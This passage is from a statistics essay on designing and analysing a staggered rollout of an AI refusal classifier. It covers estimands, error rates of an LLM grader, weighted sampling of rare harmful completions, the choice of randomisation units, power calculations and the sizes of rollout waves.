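Managers usually want the long-term effect, which is the hardest to estimate. Kenny and colleagues point out that estimating it requires the curve to flatten before the study ends, and that the estimates are usually imprecise. The 42-group launch can follow the curve for only ten weeks, and if the values are 30, 27, 24, 21 and 18, there is no reason to think the decline will stop at 18.

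The total effect differs from the others when users move between groups. Suppose that in period 4, when half the clusters have the classifier, blocked users take some of their requests to accounts in waiting clusters and obtain 10 extra harmful completions there per 100,000 conversations. The rate is then 30 in clusters with the classifier and 70 in waiting clusters, a difference of 40. Once every cluster has the classifier, blocked users can no longer switch to a waiting cluster. The rate is then 30 everywhere, compared with 60 if no cluster had the classifier, so the total effect is 30.

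*Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) notes that a time-averaged effect, taken over exposure time, is well defined only if the effect does not also change with calendar time. For example, if a new jailbreak defeats the classifier in period 5, clusters in their second fortnight of use might show an effect of 27 in period 4 and 10 in period 5, so δ(1) would have no single value. The company can still average the results, but it has to say how much weight each period gets.

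These quantities can differ widely, so a company that chooses one after seeing the data can choose the most flattering. Kenny and colleagues say that researchers must name one in advance as the primary result. In the medical guideline *CRT-Estimands Framework*, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) tell researchers to state what length of exposure the effect refers to and whether each person or each cluster counts equally in the average. The weighting hardly matters with 42 equal clusters, but it would if one cluster contained a customer with half the traffic. For this launch, the time-averaged effect over the first ten weeks is a sensible primary result because there is a waiting group throughout.

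### When the grader makes mistakes

The launch produces 29.4 million conversations, far too many for people to read, so the company will probably use an AI model as its grader. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations that the grader labels harmful, and *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it labels harmless. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity is 0.9995, which means 50 false alarms in every 100,000 harmless conversations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between the true rate and the rate that such a grader records:

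recorded rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

In the waiting clusters, the grader catches 54 of the 60 harmful completions and raises 50 false alarms, for a total of 104. In the clusters with the classifier, it catches 27 of 30 and raises another 50 false alarms, for a total of 77. The company therefore records a fall of 26%, although the true fall is 50%. Nearly half of the conversations labelled harmful in the waiting clusters are harmless, even though the grader correctly labels 99.95% of harmless conversations.

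Subtracting one group's recorded rate from the other's removes the false alarms:

recorded difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Here that is 0.8995 × 30, or about 27. The difference is only 10% too small, but the percentage is about half what it should be. A company that has not corrected for grader error should therefore report the difference per 100,000 conversations and leave out the percentage.

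All this assumes that the grader makes the same errors in both groups, which is unlikely when only one group has a refusal classifier. False alarms tend to come from harmless answers on sensitive subjects, such as an explanation of how a toxin acts on nerves. The classifier replaces some of those answers with short refusals, which almost any grader will label harmless. Suppose false alarms fall from 50 to 20 per 100,000 in the clusters with the classifier.

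| Situation | Recorded rate, waiting | Recorded rate, with classifier | Recorded fall | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors in both groups | 104 | 77 | 27 | 30 |
| Fewer false alarms with the classifier | 104 | 47 | 57 | 30 |
| Fewer false alarms, and the classifier prevents no harm | 104 | 74 | 30 | 0 |

The last row should worry the company most, because a classifier that blocked only harmless questions about toxins would appear to prevent 30 harmful completions per 100,000, exactly what the company forecast.

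An analyst can correct a recorded rate by turning the relation round:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a hand-labelled sample called a calibration set. For the waiting clusters, it recovers the true 60. But each group needs its own calibration set. If the company applied the waiting clusters' false-alarm rate to the clusters with the classifier, it would subtract 50 from 47 and get a negative harm rate.

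An analyst can tell that a result that absurd is wrong, but not every error is so obvious. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used an AI grader to compare two models on biology questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, because the grader was much worse at judging that model's answers than the other's. Using the same formula but estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points, so neither correction made this grader useful.

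Fiedler suggests calculating J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, separately for each group and distrusting the comparison if the two values differ. This is good advice for test scores, but it is too coarse for rare harms. In the example above, J is 0.8995 in the waiting clusters and 0.8998 in the others. That difference is small, yet it accounts for the jump from 27 to 57. The company should report the two false-alarm rates themselves.

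Estimating rates that low from random conversations would take hundreds of thousands of human labels. Having people check only the conversations the grader flags requires far fewer labels, about 104 per 100,000 conversations in the waiting clusters and 47 in the others. After they remove the false alarms, 54 and 27 remain. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.90 corrects for the cases it missed and gives 60 and 30 per 100,000. The company should check the sensitivity in both groups too, since people who adapt to the classifier may also write in ways that the grader misses.

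### Why the classifier cannot grade itself

The easiest grader to use is the refusal classifier, because it already scores every conversation. Suppose that in every 100,000 conversations it flags 30 of the 60 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. In the waiting clusters, it would label those 80 conversations as harmful. In the clusters where it is switched on, it has already blocked all 80, so it would find none. Any classifier used to grade itself this way would show a 100% reduction in harm, however inaccurate it was. In this example, half the harmful requests would still get through, and the company would count 50 refusals of harmless requests as successes.

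In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe a Pinterest experiment that removed content in two categories when a model's score passed a threshold. A measure based on the same scores showed falls of 27% and 36% in how often users saw such content. Separate labels from a large language model showed falls of 19% and 24%. Xu and colleagues read this as agreement in direction and size, and chance may explain part of the gap. But the score-based measure showed the larger fall in both categories, as one would expect when the same model is used to filter and to measure.

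The grader should therefore be a different model from the classifier, checked against labels from people who did not build the classifier, and the company should use the same version of the grader throughout the launch. Hiding which group a conversation came from also helps. This is easy for benign refusals, because the grader can judge the user's request without seeing the reply, and requests look much the same in both groups. It is harder for harmful completions, because the grader has to read the reply, including any reply from a weaker model that the classifier sent the request to.

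### Finding 60 conversations in 100,000

A large grader may be too expensive to run on every conversation, and grading a random sample wastes most of the effort on harmless conversations. If the company draws 2,000 of a cluster's 100,000 conversations at random, it can expect to find 1.2 harmful completions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, which is also rare.

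Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score. The system then samples items with probability proportional to views × (risk score + a small constant). The constant allows items with a risk score of zero to be sampled. A separate language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. The risk scores affect which items are labelled but not the labels themselves, so poor scores make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

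The hypothetical company can use a simple version with two bands. Say 5,000 of a cluster's 100,000 conversations score high, and these contain 50 of the 60 harmful completions. The other 95,000 contain the remaining 10. The company samples 1,000 conversations from each band, so each sampled conversation counts as 5 in the high band and 95 in the low band. On average, the sample contains 10 harmful completions from the high band and about 0.105 from the low band, so the average estimate is 10 × 5 + 0.105 × 95 ≈ 60. The sample contains about eight times as many harmful completions as a random sample of the same size. Pinterest's gain in three policy areas ranged from 6 to 11 times.

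The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, falls from about 54 per 100,000 to about 34. That is still far too large to be useful for a single cluster, but averaging over the 21 clusters still waiting in period 4 reduces it to about 7. Sampling every cluster in every period this way takes 588,000 labels. For comparison, Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day.

The blocking classifier can supply the risk scores, but it must not supply the labels. The company would run it in the waiting clusters without letting it block anything, and would score the user's request in every group, so that the same kinds of conversation have the same chance of selection with or without blocking.

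Labelling more examples does not correct a grader's errors. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, ambiguous cases and shifts in topic move the daily figure more than sampling error does. Pinterest tests its labelling model against examples labelled by policy experts, sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, and repeats the expert test to catch drift. It monitors the model's error rates but prefers not to correct its main figure for them. The company launching a refusal classifier does need to make that correction, because its grader's false alarms are about as numerous as the cases of harm it is measuring.

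Weighted sampling also makes some of those false alarms greatly distort the estimate. If the grader labels one harmless conversation from the low band as harmful, the cluster's estimated rate rises by 95, more than three times the effect the company is trying to detect. Pinterest keeps its sampled items so that people can check the few that dominate an estimate. The company should have a person read every flagged conversation from the low band before it enters the calculation.

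## Choosing users, organisations or regions as units, and how many are needed

Even if the company counts harmful completions perfectly in every cluster, chance can make the classifier look more or less effective than it is. The likely size of this error depends mostly on how many separate units the company compares, so the company has to decide what to treat as a unit.

### From a single user to a whole country

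A company that gives each account its own start date has hundreds of thousands of units. If it sets dates by country, it has a few dozen at most, but people who share logins, advice and jailbreaks are more likely to start on the same day. Larger units therefore reduce contact between users who have the mitigation and users who don't have it yet, but they make the estimate less precise.

| Unit | Contact it keeps together | Contact that still crosses |
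|---|---|---|
| Account | People who share a login | One person's several accounts, colleagues, friends |
| Person, with all linked accounts | One person's accounts | Colleagues, friends, online forums |
| Organisation | Colleagues, and customers of the organisation's own product | Employees' private accounts, online forums |
| Region | Most friends and colleagues, local online groups | Worldwide forums, people who disguise their location |
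| Country | National news, laws and holidays as well | Worldwide forums, people who disguise their location |

Medical researchers also randomise groups when people affect each other. Watson and colleagues give the example of infectious diseases, where one person's outcome depends on other people's. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of support workers who encouraged breastfeeding. Its researchers randomised whole midwifery teams because they feared that the workers would also help mothers in the comparison group.

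For an AI product, the account is usually the smallest practical unit, because the company cannot give the classifier to only some of the people who share a login, such as a family or small office. This reduces precision only slightly, since few people share each account.

People with several accounts are a bigger problem. When half the clusters have the classifier, someone with three accounts in randomly chosen clusters has a three-in-four chance of having at least one account with it and at least one without. The company can link accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device, and give each linked set one start date. It should use only links that existed before the launch, because a refusal can prompt a user to open another account. New accounts that match no existing user could have the classifier from their first day and be left out of the analysis. Otherwise, a blocked user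 could keep opening accounts until one landed in a cluster still without the classifier.

Many business customers reach the model through an API key, a credential that lets their software send it requests. A single key may serve a school's homework helper with 200,000 pupils, and the AI company may be unable to tell the pupils apart. Even if the customer passes on an identifier for each pupil, applying the mitigation to only half of them would make the product behave inconsistently, and the customer's engineers might work around the difference. Treating the organisation, with all its keys, as one unit is safer. A customer with a third of all traffic would dominate whichever wave it joined, so the AI company should probably launch to that customer separately and report its results on their own.

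A sensible approach is to start with linked accounts and merge them into larger units only where the company's records show real contact between them, because each merger leaves fewer units to compare.

### If every conversation were independent

*Power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and count an effect as detected if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. If conversations were independent of each other, a two-arm test would need

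conversations per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the rate of harm without the classifier and p₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a fall from 60 to 30 per 100,000 takes about 78,000 conversations per arm. Detecting a 10% fall, from 60 to 54, takes about 2.5 million per arm. The requirement grows 25-fold because the difference is a fifth as large, and it grows further because the larger number of remaining cases adds noise.

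The company would need more than two clusters, even though each produces 100,000 conversations in a fortnight. If it gave the classifier to one cluster and compared it with one other, one of the two might be full of security researchers. Reading more of their conversations would measure that cluster's rate more precisely, but it wouldn't make the cluster any more like the other one.

### What a cluster of 100,000 conversations is worth

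The *intracluster correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between clusters. When the outcome is rare, even a small ρ can mean large differences between clusters. Suppose ρ is 0.0001 and the average rate is 60 per 100,000. The total variance is then about 0.0006, so the variance between clusters is 0.0001 × 0.0006, and its square root is about 24 per 100,000. Roughly two-thirds of clusters would have underlying rates between 36 and 84 per 100,000.

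*Optimal Bayesian stepped-wedge cluster randomised trial designs for binary outcome data* (Etfer, Wason and Grayling, 2024) uses a trial in Washington State on treating the partners of people with chlamydia or gonorrhoea. The trial's ρ was about 0.005, fifty times the AI example's. But the outcome occurred in about 8% of people, so clusters typically differed from the average by about a quarter of it, compared with two-fifths in the AI example. A company should estimate ρ from its own logs, because using this trial's 0.005 would mean assuming that its clusters typically differ from the average by 170 per 100,000, nearly three times the average.

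To allow for ρ, planners multiply the sample by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of conversations in each cluster. With m = 100,000 and ρ = 0.0001, the design effect is 11. The 78,000 conversations become about 860,000, or nine cluster-periods per arm. These have to come from nine different clusters, because watching one cluster for nine periods would not average out what is peculiar to it. For a 10% fall the company would need about 273 clusters per arm.

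Dividing a cluster's size, m, by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations it is equivalent to. A cluster of 100,000 conversations is equivalent to about 9,100 independent ones, and a cluster ten times larger is equivalent to about 9,900. However large the cluster, this number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10,000. Hemming and colleagues use this limit to derive a quick check for two-arm trials. The number of clusters per arm must exceed n × ρ, where n is the sample each arm would need if outcomes were independent. To detect a halving of harm, n × ρ is 7.8, so the company needs at least eight clusters in each arm.

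The breastfeeding trial had 20 midwifery teams per arm and aimed to detect a rise from 40% to 50%, which would take 385 women per arm if their outcomes were independent. Earlier trials suggested that ρ was between 0.005 and 0.07. At 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough, but at 0.07, n × ρ is 27, which is more than the 20 teams available, so the trial could not reach 80% power however many women each team recruited.

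Small units largely avoid this limit. Suppose the company randomises individual people, each has 20 conversations in four weeks, and ρ within a person is 0.02. The design effect is 1.38, and detecting a 10% fall requires 3.4 million conversations per arm, fewer than the 4.2 million the company has. But if blocked requests move to people without the classifier, as in the earlier example, the company would measure an effect of about 40, with a standard error of only 1.8, when the total effect is 30.

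The company could also randomly assign accounts to 42 groups. The groups would then have almost identical rates, and ρ would be close to zero. But random assignment would scatter colleagues and friends across the groups, so they would be no better than single accounts at keeping contact between users within one unit. Grouping people who know each other keeps more of that contact within units, but such people also tend to use the product in similar ways, which raises ρ.

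### The Hussey and Hughes model

The design effect suits a single comparison between two sets of clusters. In a staggered launch, each cluster also has its own past, which helps to predict its later rate. Hussey and Hughes published the usual model for this case in 2007. Baio, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Sample size calculation for a stepped wedge trial*, set it out as

outcome = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + Xᵢⱼθ + e

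This is the earlier model of cluster levels and period effects in symbols. The cluster level is now the overall average, μ, plus cluster i's lasting difference from it, αᵢ. The period effect is βⱼ, Xᵢⱼ is the 0 or 1 in the launch grid, θ is the classifier's effect, and e is the chance variation of a single conversation. The model treats the αᵢ as random draws from a normal distribution with variance a². The variance of the estimated effect is then

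variance = I s² (s² + J a²) ÷ [(IU − W) s² + (U² + IJU − JW − IV) a²]

I is the number of clusters (42), and J is the number of periods (7). s² is the chance variance of one cluster's rate in one period, which is the variance of a single conversation divided by the number of conversations. U, W and V come from the same grid, which has one row for each cluster. U is the number of 1s (147), W is the sum of the squared column totals (4,459), and V is the sum of the squared row totals (637).

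With rates per 100,000, s² is about 60, because a count that averages 60 has a variance of about 60, and a² is about 600. The formula gives a variance of 2.5, or a standard error of 1.6 per 100,000. Power follows from

power = Φ(θ ÷ standard error − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The launch would be almost certain to detect a halving, and it would have 96% power to detect a 10% fall. A two-arm test of a single period would need 273 clusters per arm for that. The staggered launch does so much better because comparing a cluster with its own past removes its lasting difference from the others.

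How much the past helps depends on a quantity that Kenny and colleagues write as φ:

φ = a² ÷ (a² + s²)

φ is the reliability of a cluster-period mean, the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences between clusters. Under this model, it is also the correlation between one cluster's rates in two different periods. In the hypothetical launch, φ is 600 ÷ 660, or about 0.91. Kenny and colleagues show that φ rises quickly with cluster size. With ρ at 0.05, it is 0.34 for 10 people per cluster-period and 0.72 for 50. The company's ρ is 500 times smaller, but its φ is higher because its clusters are much larger. In Roth and Sant'Anna's two-period estimate, the best weight β for the earlier gap would equal φ.

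### Why more traffic stops helping

The Hussey and Hughes formula understates the variance of the estimate for clusters this large. As conversations accumulate, s² shrinks toward zero, and the variance calculated from the formula shrinks with it. A company that relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that enough traffic can make up for having very few clusters.

Real clusters also differ from each other in temporary ways. One has exams this fortnight, and another has just discovered a jailbreak. More conversations measure the exam fortnight more exactly but do not remove it. Watson and colleagues give a formula by Girling and Hemming that adds a variance for these temporary differences, ω², so that s² becomes

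s² = ω² + (variance of one conversation ÷ number of conversations)

The *cluster autocorrelation* is the share of the variance between clusters that lasts from period to period. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.75, roughly the median in a collection of past trials, for many of its calculations. If the company's clusters have the same autocorrelation, the variance of 600 between them splits into 450 for lasting differences and 150 for temporary ones. The correlation between a cluster's rates in two periods then drops from 0.91 to 0.68, and the standard error of the effect rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

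Ten times the traffic would reduce that standard error only to 2.54, and unlimited traffic only to 2.49. Doubling the number of clusters would reduce it to 2.1. Splitting the existing traffic among 84 clusters of 50,000 conversations would reduce it to 2.3, if the smaller clusters differed from each other no more than the current ones do.

### Power when the effect varies with time

The staggered-launch calculations so far use an *immediate-effect model*, which assumes that the full effect appears at once and then stays constant. This is unlikely for a classifier, because attackers learn to evade it. NIH, the US medical research agency, advises researchers to assume that the effect varies with exposure time unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Researchers can instead estimate a separate effect at each exposure time and average them.

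Kenny and colleagues find that, with that flexibility, trials commonly need 1.5 to 3 times the sample, and often much more, to keep 90% power for the time-averaged effect. Adding enough clusters always works, but sometimes no number of extra people per cluster is enough. The increase depends on which exposure times the average includes. In a design with six waves and small clusters, the number of clusters had to rise by a factor of 1.7 for the average over all six exposure times, 1.4 for the first five and 1.1 for the first three. Including later exposure times requires more clusters because fewer waves provide data on them, and only the earliest wave reaches the last.

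The 42-group launch also has six waves, but its clusters' rates are more strongly correlated over time, so averaging the effect over exposure times increases the variance more. Averaging over the first five exposure times, or ten weeks, gives twice the variance of the immediate-effect model, and including the sixth gives 2.5 times.

| Assumptions for the 42-group launch | Standard error, per 100,000 | Smallest fall it can detect with 80% power |
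|---|---|---|
| Only lasting differences between clusters, constant effect | 1.6 | 4.5 (7%) |
| A quarter of the variance between clusters is temporary, constant effect | 2.9 | 8.2 (14%) |
| The same, but the effect may vary; average over ten weeks | 4.1 | 11.5 (19%) |
| The same, with only 2,000 conversations labelled per cluster-period | 8.6 | 24 (40%) |

The last row matters most to a company that cannot grade everything. With the two-band sampling described earlier, the sampling error in each cluster's rate per period is about 34 per 100,000, which is larger than the differences between clusters. More labels would help a great deal here, but more traffic would not. With 2,000 labels per cluster-period, the launch has about 94% power if the classifier steadily prevents 30 harmful completions per 100,000, and about 79% if the effect fades and averages 24. Neither of the bottom two rows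 gives enough power to detect a 10% fall.

Tracking how the effect fades takes even more data than estimating its average. In an eight-wave design, Kenny and colleagues needed 6 people per cluster-period to estimate the effect at the first exposure time and 36 to estimate it at the sixth. The cheapest improvement they found was adding data from before the launch. When there were no temporary differences between clusters, one extra period at the start raised power by roughly 8% and three raised it by roughly 18%. The gain is smaller when such differences exist, and extra periods after every cluster had started added little. An AI company may already have months of earlier conversations in its logs, so it would pay only to label them.

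The rollout schedule also affects the variance of the estimate. In *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects*, Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026) calculate that allowing the effect to vary over time multiplies this variance by 2.27 in a rollout with 24 clusters and five periods. The factor falls to 1.52 if four of the clusters don't receive the mitigation until the study ends.

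Testing whether the effect varies, and using the simpler model if the test finds nothing, is a risky way to avoid this burden. Halkiewicz and Alexeev reanalysed a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients in 18 facilities and found no sign that the effect varied. But the test had only a 37% chance of detecting variation large enough to halve the simpler model's coverage (how often its confidence interval contains the true average).

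### A launch over eight regions

Suppose the company uses eight regions as units because users within a region talk to each other. A two-arm test would then have four regions per arm, fewer than the minimum of eight per arm that the check above requires. Even with unlimited traffic, the test would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a halving of harm.

Regions also differ greatly in size. Suppose their shares of traffic are 40, 20, 12, 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2%. Hemming and colleagues adjust the check for unequal sizes, in effect multiplying the required number of clusters by 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of cluster size divided by its mean. Here the multiplier is 1.9, so the company would need 15 regions per arm. These eight regions provide about as much information as four equal ones. The company could avoid most of this loss by counting each region equally, but it would then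 measure the effect in the average region rather than on the average conversation.

A staggered launch does better because each region can be compared with its own past. Suppose the regions are equal in size, one starts in each period, and they differ from each other as much as the 42 clusters do. If the effect may vary with exposure time, the average effect over the first seven exposure times has a standard error of 7.4 per 100,000 even with unlimited traffic, so the launch could detect a fall of about 35%. But people in a region share news, holidays and often a language, so temporary differences between regions are probably larger than those between clusters. If both the lasting and the temporary differences are twice as large, the standard error is 14.8, and the company again has about an even chance of detecting a halving, however many conversations it collects.

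With so few units, the standard error is unreliable. Lee and Cheung (2024), in *The fixed-effects model for robust analysis of stepped-wedge cluster trials*, simulated trials with 3 to 10 clusters. The usual analysis, which treats cluster levels as random draws, often produced false positives. Of two standard corrections for small samples, Satterthwaite's could still give too many false positives, and Kenward and Roger's could give too few, which makes real effects harder to detect. A model that estimated each cluster's level separately kept the false positive rate at its intended level without losing much power.

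Other simulations mostly gave similar results. Ouyang and Wong found the same pattern for the two corrections with a small number of clusters of unequal size. *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes* examines trials that collect data only around each cluster's start date. It favours Satterthwaite's correction for ten clusters or fewer, but still finds a risk of false positives. It also cites work by Grantham and colleagues in which Kenward and Roger's correction performed well for stepped-wedge trials with few clusters. The best correction therefore depends on the design and on how outcomes are correlated.

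Baio and colleagues recommend simulating a trial when its details do not fit the formulas. An AI company can do this with real data by taking seven past periods in which it launched no safeguard, assigning its units random imaginary start dates, running the planned analysis, and repeating this a thousand times. The spread of the estimates shows the real standard error, and the share that are significant shows the real false-positive rate. To measure power, the company can relabel half the harmful completions after each imaginary start date as harmless and see how often the analysis detects the fall. If the analysis fails these checks with eight regions but passes them with 42 groups of linked accounts, the company can reject the regional launch before delaying the classifier for anyone.

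## Assigning start dates

Suppose the company has settled on 42 clusters of linked accounts. It now has to decide how many clusters start in each period, and which ones. The number per period affects both the precision of the estimate and how many conversations go unprotected. The company must assign clusters to periods at random, but it can rule out the worst assignments in advance.

### How many clusters start in each period

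Xiong and colleagues treat the number of starts as an optimisation problem. A planner has a fixed number of units and periods, cannot withdraw the treatment, and picks each unit's start period so that the estimated effect has the smallest variance. Their outcome model is

outcome = αᵢ + βₜ + τ₀z(i,t) + τ₁z(i,t−1) + … + (traits of cluster i × conditions in period t) + e

As before, αᵢ is the cluster's level and βₜ is the period effect. z(i,t) is 1 if cluster i has the classifier in period t and 0 otherwise. τ₀ is the immediate effect, and τ₁ is the further change one period later. The traits term allows a period to affect some clusters more than others, and e is noise, which is independent between clusters and periods in the simplest version of the model.

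With a constant effect and no traits to account for, the best schedule raises the share of clusters with the classifier in a straight line over time. If clusters had no lasting differences, the best schedule would treat half of them in every period, because a comparison between two groups is most precise when they are the same size. If there were no period effects, it would switch every cluster halfway through, so that each spent equal time with and without the classifier. A real launch has both lasting differences and period effects, so the best schedule lies between these extremes.

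The slope of that line comes from a short calculation. The estimate uses only the part of z(i,t) that the cluster's average and the period's average do not already explain. Square that part, add it up over all periods, and average over clusters, and the result is the *information per cluster*. The variance of the estimated effect is σ² ÷ (number of clusters × information), where σ² is the variance of the noise in one cluster-period. If no cluster switches back, the information depends only on wₜ, the share of clusters with the classifier in period t:

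information = A − B

A = sum over t of wₜ(2t − 1 − T) ÷ T

B = sum over t of (wₜ − w̄)²

Here T is the number of periods and w̄ is the average of the shares. Raising wₜ slightly changes A by (2t − 1 − T) ÷ T and B by 2(wₜ − w̄) for each unit of increase. At the best schedule these two must be equal, which gives wₜ = w̄ + (2t − 1 − T) ÷ 2T. If w̄ is one half, this becomes

wₜ = (2t − 1) ÷ 2T

With 42 clusters and seven periods, the numbers with the classifier are 3, 9, 15, 21, 27, 33 and 39. Three clusters start in period 1, six more start in each later period, and three wait until the study is over. The information is then

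A = (1×(−6) + 3×(−4) + 5×(−2) + 7×0 + 9×2 + 11×4 + 13×6) ÷ 98 = 1.143

B = (36 + 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 + 36) ÷ 196 = 0.571

so A − B = 0.571. The same formula gives the figures for other schedules.

| Schedule | Clusters with the classifier, periods 1 to 7 | Information per cluster | Variance above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The straight-line rule | 3, 9, 15, 21, 27, 33, 39 | 0.571 | 0% |
| The same, with three fewer in every period | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 0.571 | 0% |
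| Larger first and last waves | 0, 9, 15, 21, 27, 33, 42 | 0.561 | 2% |
| Six equal waves | 0, 7, 14, 21, 28, 35, 42 | 0.556 | 3% |
| Half start in period 4, half never | 0, 0, 0, 21, 21, 21, 21 | 0.429 | 33% |
| Cautious ramp | 0, 1, 2, 4, 10, 21, 42 | 0.383 | 49% |

Lowering every share by the same amount changes neither A nor B, so the company can keep period 1 free of the classifier without losing precision. Six clusters, instead of three, are then still without the classifier at the end. Six equal waves are nearly as precise, and they are simpler to run. The cautious ramp, however, would need about 63 clusters to match the precision that the straight-line rule achieves with 42.

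In the running example, σ² is about 210 if the company grades every conversation, of which 60 comes from chance variation in the counts and 150 from temporary differences between clusters. The standard error is then 3.0 per 100,000 for both the straight-line rule and six equal waves, and 3.6 for the cautious ramp.

These rankings depend on how well a cluster's past predicts its future. According to Halkiewicz and Alexeev, Girling and Hemming found in 2016 that the most precise design for a constant effect combines a staggered launch with a two-arm test. The staggered share of the design should equal the share of the variance in clusters' whole-study averages that comes from lasting differences between clusters. That share is about 94% if the company grades everything, so the best schedule is almost entirely staggered. With only 2,000 labelled conversations per cluster-period, sampling error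 makes each cluster's past less predictive of its future, and the share falls to about 71%. The best launch would then keep more clusters in one condition throughout the study.

### Effects that change after the start

The straight-line rule is best for an effect that is complete in the first fortnight. The effect of the fading classifier described earlier keeps changing after that. It prevents 30 harmful completions per 100,000 in a cluster's first fortnight, 27 in the second and 24 in the third. In the notation of Xiong and colleagues, τ₀ is 30 and τ₁ and τ₂ are both −3, counting prevented completions as positive.

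Xiong and colleagues' schedule for this case maximises the combined precision of τ₀, τ₁ and τ₂. To estimate τ₂, an analyst needs a steady rise in the share of clusters that had the classifier *two periods ago*, which trails the current share by two periods. No schedule can make the current and lagged shares all rise in a straight line from the first period to the last. The best compromise is an S-shaped curve. In the version published in 2024, they summarise it as a fraction of units entering treatment that is low at first, then high, then low again.

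For seven periods and one lagged effect, the formula gives six waves of exactly seven clusters. With two lagged effects, about 5, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 5 clusters start in periods 2 to 7, so the curve is only slightly S-shaped in a launch this short.

Xiong and colleagues tested their schedules on records of flu visits in 185 American metropolitan areas, to which they added a simulated treatment with two lagged effects. With 25 areas, the S-shaped schedule had a smaller error than a design with 50 areas in which half started treatment at the midpoint and the rest never started. The S-shaped schedule needed only about 10% fewer areas than a straight-line schedule, and when the effect had no lags, the straight line was better by about 5%. A company unsure which of these last two schedules to use therefore loses little by choosing the wrong one.

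More seriously, the S-shaped schedule may give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. It gives weight to every τ separately, but the company's primary result is the average effect over ten weeks. The S-curve is also proven optimal for a seven-period launch only if the effect settles within two periods of the start, and attackers may keep learning for much longer.

The effects of long exposure are the hardest to measure. For a cluster's fifth fortnight of use, the analyst can only compare the first wave with the last, in period 6. Six equal waves put seven clusters on each side of this comparison. The S-curve puts five on each side, which makes the variance 40% larger than with equal waves. With nine clusters in the first wave, nine in the last and six in each of the others, the variance is 22% smaller than with equal waves. That schedule is also slightly more precise for a constant effect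 and leaves clusters waiting for the same total time, so it is better than equal waves if the company can handle nine starts at once.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects*, reach a similar conclusion about the last wave, whose clusters provide the only untreated comparison for the longest exposure. In a simulation based on the Washington State trial of treating patients' partners, choosing wave sizes to account for this roughly halved the variance of the estimated effect at the longest exposure.

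They also show that the schedule changes what a simple analysis measures, so the same classifier can get different estimates under different schedules. Suppose an analyst compares clusters with and without the classifier in each period and averages the differences. In a seven-period launch with equal waves, a cluster's first fortnight of use gets 46% of the weight and its fifth only 4%. For the fading classifier, whose effect falls from 30 to 18 over those five fortnights, this analysis gives 27, although the plain average is 24.

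Halkiewicz and Alexeev searched for the schedule that minimises the variance of the estimated time-averaged effect in a launch with 24 clusters and five periods, where the effect may change freely with exposure. The best schedules held back 42% to 54% of the clusters until the study ended. In their recalculation of the tuberculosis trial in 18 facilities, holding back four to eight facilities would have cut that variance by 44% to 54%, without making the simpler constant-effect estimate any less precise.

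This is good evidence that a few clusters should still be waiting when the study ends. Holding back half of all clusters is harder to defend, because the objection to a long two-arm test applies again. In the running example, 21 clusters would wait through period 7 for a classifier that the company expects to halve harm.

### A cautious schedule can be the more dangerous one

Engineers often prefer something like the cautious ramp, which reaches one cluster, then two, then four, because they want to catch a faulty classifier before it affects many people. For example, a classifier that blocked 50 harmless requests per 100,000 conversations in testing might block 2,500 on live traffic.

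A fault that large shows up quickly. One cluster has about 7,100 conversations a day, so the company would see roughly 180 benign refusals on the first day instead of about four, and would not need eight weeks with fewer than five clusters to discover the problem. Smaller increases take longer to detect, but the cautious ramp measures those poorly too, because so few clusters have the classifier for most of the study.

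The other clusters are unprotected while they wait. The next table shows how many harmful completions this adds from period 2 onwards, at 30 per cluster-period of waiting, as in the earlier comparison of launches.

| Schedule | Clusters with the classifier, periods 1 to 7 | Information per cluster | Extra harmful completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal waves | 0, 7, 14, 21, 28, 35, 42 | 0.556 | 3,150 |
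| Cautious ramp | 0, 1, 2, 4, 10, 21, 42 | 0.383 | 5,160 |
| One cluster for a fortnight, then faster | 0, 1, 12, 18, 24, 30, 42 | 0.537 | 3,750 |
| Fast start, slow finish | 0, 21, 32, 38, 40, 41, 42 | 0.383 | 1,140 |

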